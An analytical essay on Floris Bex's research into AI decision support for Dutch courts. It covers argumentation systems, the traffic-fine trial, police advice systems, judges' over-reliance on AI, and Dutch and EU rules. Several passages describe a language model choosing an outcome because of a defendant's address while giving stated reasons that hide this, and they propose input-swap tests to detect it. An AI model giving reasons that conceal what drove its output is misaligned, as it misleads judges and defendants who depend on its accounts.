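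A language model may be able to weigh arguments even though it produces text by predicting the next word. Next-word prediction describes the model's output, and predicting the next word of a good legal argument may require something very like following the argument. Bex's group has studied whether neural networks, the technology behind language models, can learn the basic principles of argumentation logic. In his 2024 paper, Bex said one advantage of such networks is that they can output the reasoning along with the conclusion. If that works, explicit rules are not the only way to get legal reasoning from a machine.

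**Does it apply the right law?** Bex has better support here. In the Dutch version of his 2025 statement, published by the legal news site Advocatie, he named Dutch law as an example of what the models struggle to apply. The legal consultancy ICTRecht (2025) tested AI systems on several fields of law. They did well on privacy and intellectual property, where EU countries share much of their law, but fell short on Dutch employment and company law. On harder questions, they still scored high on privacy but scored lower on employment.

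ICTRecht also found the models excellent at analysing complex legal questions with a clear logical structure. This suggests that their trouble with employment law came more from gaps in their knowledge of Dutch law than from poor logic. If so, developers can fix part of the problem fairly simply, without any argumentation logic, by having a program look up the relevant statutes and judgments and pass them to the model before it answers. The model still has to recognise which rules govern the case. *Judicial Requirements for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025), which takes a judge's perspective, lists selecting the correct legal framework among the core abilities a court would need.

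The complaint system's stated reasons are its real ones, because the program reaches its advice by applying the rules it reports. This isn't guaranteed with a language model, which might choose an outcome because of a defendant's address and then write a good justification based on the seriousness of the offence. Neither grading its answers nor reading its justification can reveal this.

One can test for it, though. The Police Lab's Explabox, a toolkit for inspecting AI models that Bex described in his presidential address, lets developers change the input and see whether the output changes, for instance by replacing Dutch names with English ones. A court could do the same with addresses. If the proposed sentence changes but the stated reasons never mention the address, the reasons have left out something that affected the sentence. I think the possibility of such an omission is the best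 argument for Bex's preference for explicit rules, and it will remain a good one however well the models learn to reason.

### Could a language model's draft pass the test?

Bex and Prakken set their test in 2021, before ChatGPT came out, so I am inferring what it implies for a language model's draft. Their papers suggest two different answers.

If only the content of an explanation counts, an AI-written draft can give adequate reasons. It might cite the right article of law, apply it to the facts in the file and answer the losing party's best argument. A judge can check each of those steps as she would check a law journal article. Bex's complaint that no legal weighing lies behind the text would then be irrelevant, because whether an argument is sound doesn't depend on how it was produced.

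But Bex and Prakken rejected text-based predictors because nobody could tell whether their predictions rested on legal grounds. A language model fails that standard, however good its draft is. In 2021 the two standards hardly conflicted, because the text-based programs they discussed couldn't write legal reasons.

The standard a court needs depends on how much discretion the law leaves the judge. If the question is whether someone lodged an appeal in time, the judge can check the dates and the deadline, and the model's real reasons don't matter. For discretionary decisions such as sentencing, checking the content of a draft isn't enough. A model could recommend prison for the man from the Bronx and stress how serious the offence was, then recommend a conditional sentence for his accomplice and stress that he would lose his job. Either draft might be acceptable by itself, so a judge who saw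 only one could not detect that the address had influenced which considerations the model emphasised.

A court could ask the model for the best argument on each side and no recommendation, which would at least show the judge what a one-sided draft leaves out. Or it could use the model only to find the facts and let written rules determine the conclusion, as in the complaint system. Peters and colleagues cite a similar approach by Fungwacharakorn and others, in which language models extract the relevant factors from past cases and an argumentation system reasons with them. As the number of features in a case grew, this approach did better than giving a language model the whole task in a single prompt.

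That would spare judges much of the manual coding and keep the reasoning open to inspection. But some of the "facts" are already legal judgements. Whether a buyer has paid is usually easy to establish, but whether a seller's vague promises amount to deception may be the point in dispute. The model's output would then settle that question before the rules were applied.

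## Can AI advise a judge without in effect deciding the case?

Bex wants AI to support court decisions and people to make them. In his 2019 lecture, he said that even the police complaint system would never decide whether someone had really committed fraud, because that is up to a judge. This distinction is clear in principle but harder to see in a busy court, because a judge can sign a decision that a program has in effect made.

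Philipsen and Themeli (2019), in *Een introductie op de robotrechter*, expected judges to follow support systems most of the time, as they believed American judges do with estimates of reoffending risk. Using AI in court could then soon resemble judging by AI.

Bex and Prakken suggest how an outcome predictor could in effect decide a case. If a court tells its judges to consult the program before they decide, they may feel pressure to accept its prediction as the legally correct answer. They may then become intellectually "lazy". Bex and Prakken present this as a danger and cite no study in which it happened.

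Conscientious judges could come under pressure too. Ashley Karsemeijer, writing in the same 2019 journal issue as Philipsen and Themeli, borrowed the author Jamie Susskind's example that nobody would now operate on a brain without an MRI scan. If consulting a legal program became equally normal, ignoring its advice might count as negligence, and the advice would bind people although no law required them to follow it.

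### How to find out

Because there is no answer key for a good legal explanation, Bex and Prakken want legal experts to rate a system's explanations, much as doctors once rated the diagnoses and treatment advice of MYCIN, an early medical program. They also want experiments on whether people make better decisions with the system. They write that its score on past cases is "completely irrelevant" to that question.

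Only the experiments can detect the pressure the researchers fear, since experts might approve of every explanation even if judges had stopped thinking for themselves. The experiments have to include some wrong advice and record what people do with it, because counting how often people follow the system isn't enough. Suppose a system gives the wrong answer in 10 of 100 appeals, and two clerks each follow it in 90. One departs from it only in the 10 cases where it is wrong, and makes no mistakes. The other follows it in those 10 and departs from it in 10 where it is right, so she makes 20 mistakes.

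Such studies are still uncommon. In his presidential address, Bex cited counts from 2013 and 2015, when only about 10 percent of the field's application papers tested how people performed with the system or whether it was usable in practice. Of five application papers at the 2023 conference, two involved people in the evaluation, and one of those tested the system with its actual users. The share was higher in the field's journal for 2023, at 30 percent or more by an informal count.

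According to Bex, judges and police officers have little time for a prototype that may never go into use, so he suggests students as substitutes. Students can show whether an explanation is understandable, but they are poorly suited to testing the effects of pressure because they have no backlog of cases and no court expecting them to use the program.

### The traffic-fine trial

Bex helped run a study of appeals against fines for minor traffic offences, such as bad parking or slight speeding, with legal professionals at the Oost-Brabant district court. The court chose these appeals because they were numerous and legally simple, and because it wanted to get through them faster. The prosecution service also had the files in digital form.

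Van der Put (2019), in *Kan artificiële intelligentie de rechtspraak betoveren?*, described the system at an early stage. Van der Put, Bex, the researcher Daan Kolkman and an engineer built it in close consultation with the court's judges and clerks. They needed at least 10,000 past rulings and preferably 20,000, so they added cases from a second district court and published rulings of the appeal court. Establishing that they were allowed to use the data took months.

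The system first checked whether the driver had paid the fine, when and how much, which affects whether the court can hear the appeal. Clerks had usually looked this up by hand. The system then extracted the point in dispute and the prosecutor's reasons from the prosecutor's decision. Next it listed earlier cases about similar offences, ranked by similarity, with links to the files and an overview of how courts and judges had differed. Finally, it proposed the most likely decision based on how the similar cases had ended.

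That last step is very close to what Bex and Prakken argued against in 2021, because the usual outcome of similar cases is a prediction. In 2019 Bex had expected a system for these appeals to need explicit legal rules. According to Tilburg University's *Artificial intelligence can help judges improve efficiency and quality* (2022), a press release on van der Put's doctoral thesis, the system could not yet take statutes and case law into account by itself when proposing a decision. Nor could it determine what the facts meant in law. The links did give a clerk more than a prediction, because she could open the earlier cases and read why they had ended as they did, but she had to find those reasons herself.

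The early version also often couldn't read the drivers' letters of appeal, which the court had scanned and some of which were handwritten. Its information about a case therefore came mainly from the prosecutor, whose decision the driver was contesting. A proposal based on that information could favour upholding the fine without anyone intending it.

*Justitia ex machina* (Kolkman, Bex and colleagues, 2024) reported on the trial. The team used action research, in which researchers take part in the work they are studying, so the people who evaluated the system had also helped to develop it. They drew on interviews, observations, documents and an experiment with users, and compared decisions made by the system, by people using it and by people without it. Legal experts' decisions changed when they used the system. The paper's abstract does not give the size or direction of the change, and a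 difference alone wouldn't show which decisions were better. Kolkman, Bex and colleagues concluded that AI is best used to support legal decisions, as earlier research had.

Van der Put went further in her thesis, concluding that computers can make or at least draft decisions by themselves in certain simple cases and can support the judge in almost all others, though she also considered judges indispensable. Tilburg University reported that the traffic system saved time and gave its users a broader view of the case law, though the court had not put it into regular use by May 2022. Her conclusion about simple cases fits poorly with a system that could not work out the legal meaning of the facts in a parking dispute. Tilburg University's *PhD Defense M.J.M.A. van der Put* lists Bex as one of her three supervisors, which does not show that he shares her conclusion.

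### Who took the decision?

In his 2026 lecture, Bex said that in the traffic-fine project, as at the police, people use the AI's recommendations as support but still take the final decision themselves. But two years earlier, he and his co-authors had reported that the traffic-fine system affected what legal experts decided.

Both statements can be true, because one is about who takes the decision and the other is about what they decide. A clerk who changes her mind after reading three similar cases has still made the decision, and a system that never changed anyone's mind would be no help. But the statement in the lecture is less reassuring than it sounds, because it would also be true of a clerk who accepted every proposal without reading the file.

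Whether the AI has in effect decided the case depends on why the decision changed. If the system points out an unpaid fine that the clerk had overlooked, she can check the payment and the court can mention it in its ruling. If she changes her draft because most appeals like this one fail, but can't say what makes them alike, the system has come close to deciding the case. An experiment that compares only outcomes would not distinguish between these two changes.

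Kolkman and colleagues argue that the way courts handle traffic appeals may reduce some of the risks. In the procedure van der Put described in 2019, a clerk drafts the decision before the hearing, and the court can change the draft in light of what comes up there. This suggests that both a clerk and a judge would review the system's proposal, and that the hearing would be a chance to raise anything the software missed in the driver's letter. The driver also risks only a fine if the decision is wrong, not imprisonment.

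These checks could fail if the clerk works the proposal into her draft and the judge trusts it as the clerk's own work. Marking the parts that came from the system would prevent this with little effort. The court could also have clerks write down their own view before they see the proposal. This would protect them from the pressure Bex and Prakken describe and show how often the system changes their minds, but it would take up some of the time the system is meant to save.

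### Is it good when people follow the advice?

The police have tested this on a larger scale, in an experiment with more than 1,700 participants that Bex described in his presidential address. The complaint system told people that they had probably not been the victims of criminal fraud and advised them not to file a report. Of those given no explanation, 40 to 60 percent filed a report anyway, compared with 20 to 35 percent of those given an explanation based on the legal rules. Bex concluded that explanations increase citizens' trust.

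More trust is a gain only if the advice is right. Good advice saves the police pointless reports and the citizen some trouble, but a convincing explanation of wrong advice makes a real victim more likely to give up. Some of the system's advice is probably wrong, since it differs from that of police case workers in about one case in ten. A good explanation should help people notice such mistakes, as when a buyer reads that she hasn't paid and can object that she has. It should make people more willing to follow good advice and less willing to follow bad advice, but Bex's account doesn't separate these two effects. The difference is crucial for a judge, because a program that can generate arguments for any prediction could also make her more confident in a wrong one.

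Police dispatchers reacted differently to another system, which predicts the route of suspects who flee by car or motorbike so that dispatchers can tell patrol cars where to intercept them. The dispatchers followed its advice only when it matched their own intuition, and explanations hardly influenced them. This creates the opposite risk, that experienced people ignore a system when its predictions are better than their own. If such a system proves faster or more accurate than people in some cases, Bex wants dispatchers to follow it, and he considers retraining users as important as improving the software.

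That makes sense for car chases, because the police can often find out afterwards which way the car went. Courts have no comparable way to check whether the program or the judge was right about a disputed judgment, so they would have much less reason to train judges to follow the program.

The system in the traffic-fine trial affected the decisions of legal experts, who were professionals too, so the dispatchers' results don't show that experienced professionals in general can resist a machine's influence. Bex warns against generalising from one kind of user or task to another. A court would therefore have to test its own judges on its own cases.

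Research by Koen Verdenius, which Bex mentioned in 2026, is more encouraging. People who had help from AI became better at recognising fraudulent web shops, and they still wanted to keep control and form their own opinion. This improvement is better evidence for a support system than users following its advice more often. It is easier to measure with web shops, though, because researchers can know in advance which ones are fraudulent.

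### What Dutch courts do now

Dutch judges have begun to use language models without waiting for such studies. *Generatieve AI en de civiele rechter op weg naar verantwoord gebruik* (2025), an article on civil judges and generative AI, discusses the best-known example, the Gelderland district court's judgment of 7 June 2024. In a dispute between neighbours about solar panels, the judge used ChatGPT to help estimate how long the panels would last and the price of electricity.

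Bex did not discuss this judgment in his 2026 lecture. In his and Prakken's terms, ChatGPT was acting as an algorithmic expert, because it estimated facts. Bex and Prakken require that the judge knows how good such a program is and that there are rules for admitting it. A general chatbot consulted by a single judge is unlikely to meet these conditions. The neighbours could also normally challenge a human expert's estimate before it counted against one of them.

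The judiciary has since become stricter. The Council for the Judiciary forbids judges and clerks from using commercial tools such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, according to Hogeschool Leiden's March 2026 presentation *GAI als onderzoekstool binnen de Rechtspraak(?)*. Since 10 December 2025, court staff have had their own assistant, RechtspraakGPT, which runs on a small OpenAI model and has no web access. They may use it to structure, summarise and rewrite texts, but not in the "primary process" of handling cases.

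That rule keeps the assistant away from decisions, but the judiciary's plans go further. Rechtspraak's *Verantwoord en innovatief* (2025), the Dutch courts' AI strategy, presents AI as a possible answer to the shortage of judges and long waiting times. It lists drafting judgments, finding case law and analysing large files among the opportunities. According to Rechtspraak's overview of 2024, the courts had already experimented that year with AI summaries at the highest court for social security cases and with grouping similar cases about coronavirus support for businesses.

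These uses can influence an outcome even though none of them predicts one. If a summary leaves out the one letter that helps a claimant, the judge may never know to consider it. The shortage of judges makes this more likely, because a judge with too many files has little time to compare summaries with the original documents.

The Rotterdam district court has tested AI that drafts the reasons for criminal sentences. If the judges settle the sentence and their main reasons first, the program helps them write, but a draft they see while still undecided may influence what they think of the defendant. Even when the judges decide first, the court loses a check on their reasoning, because a judge who writes out her own reasons sometimes discovers that they don't support the sentence she had in mind.

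The EU's AI Act draws roughly the same line as Bex. It classes AI as high-risk if it is meant to help a court research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to the facts, but not if its use is purely administrative, such as anonymising judgments. Under the act's preamble, AI may support judges, but a human must make the final decision. Developers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on the output. These duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest.

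A warning on the screen might satisfy a careless reading of that duty without making any judge more critical. In 2026 Bex asked the broader question of whether the new laws and controls on AI really work or are mainly "papieren waarborgen" (safeguards on paper). Tynke Schepers, a public administration researcher, is studying this with him and others. A court could test this for its own system by giving judges some cases with wrong advice and counting how often they notice.
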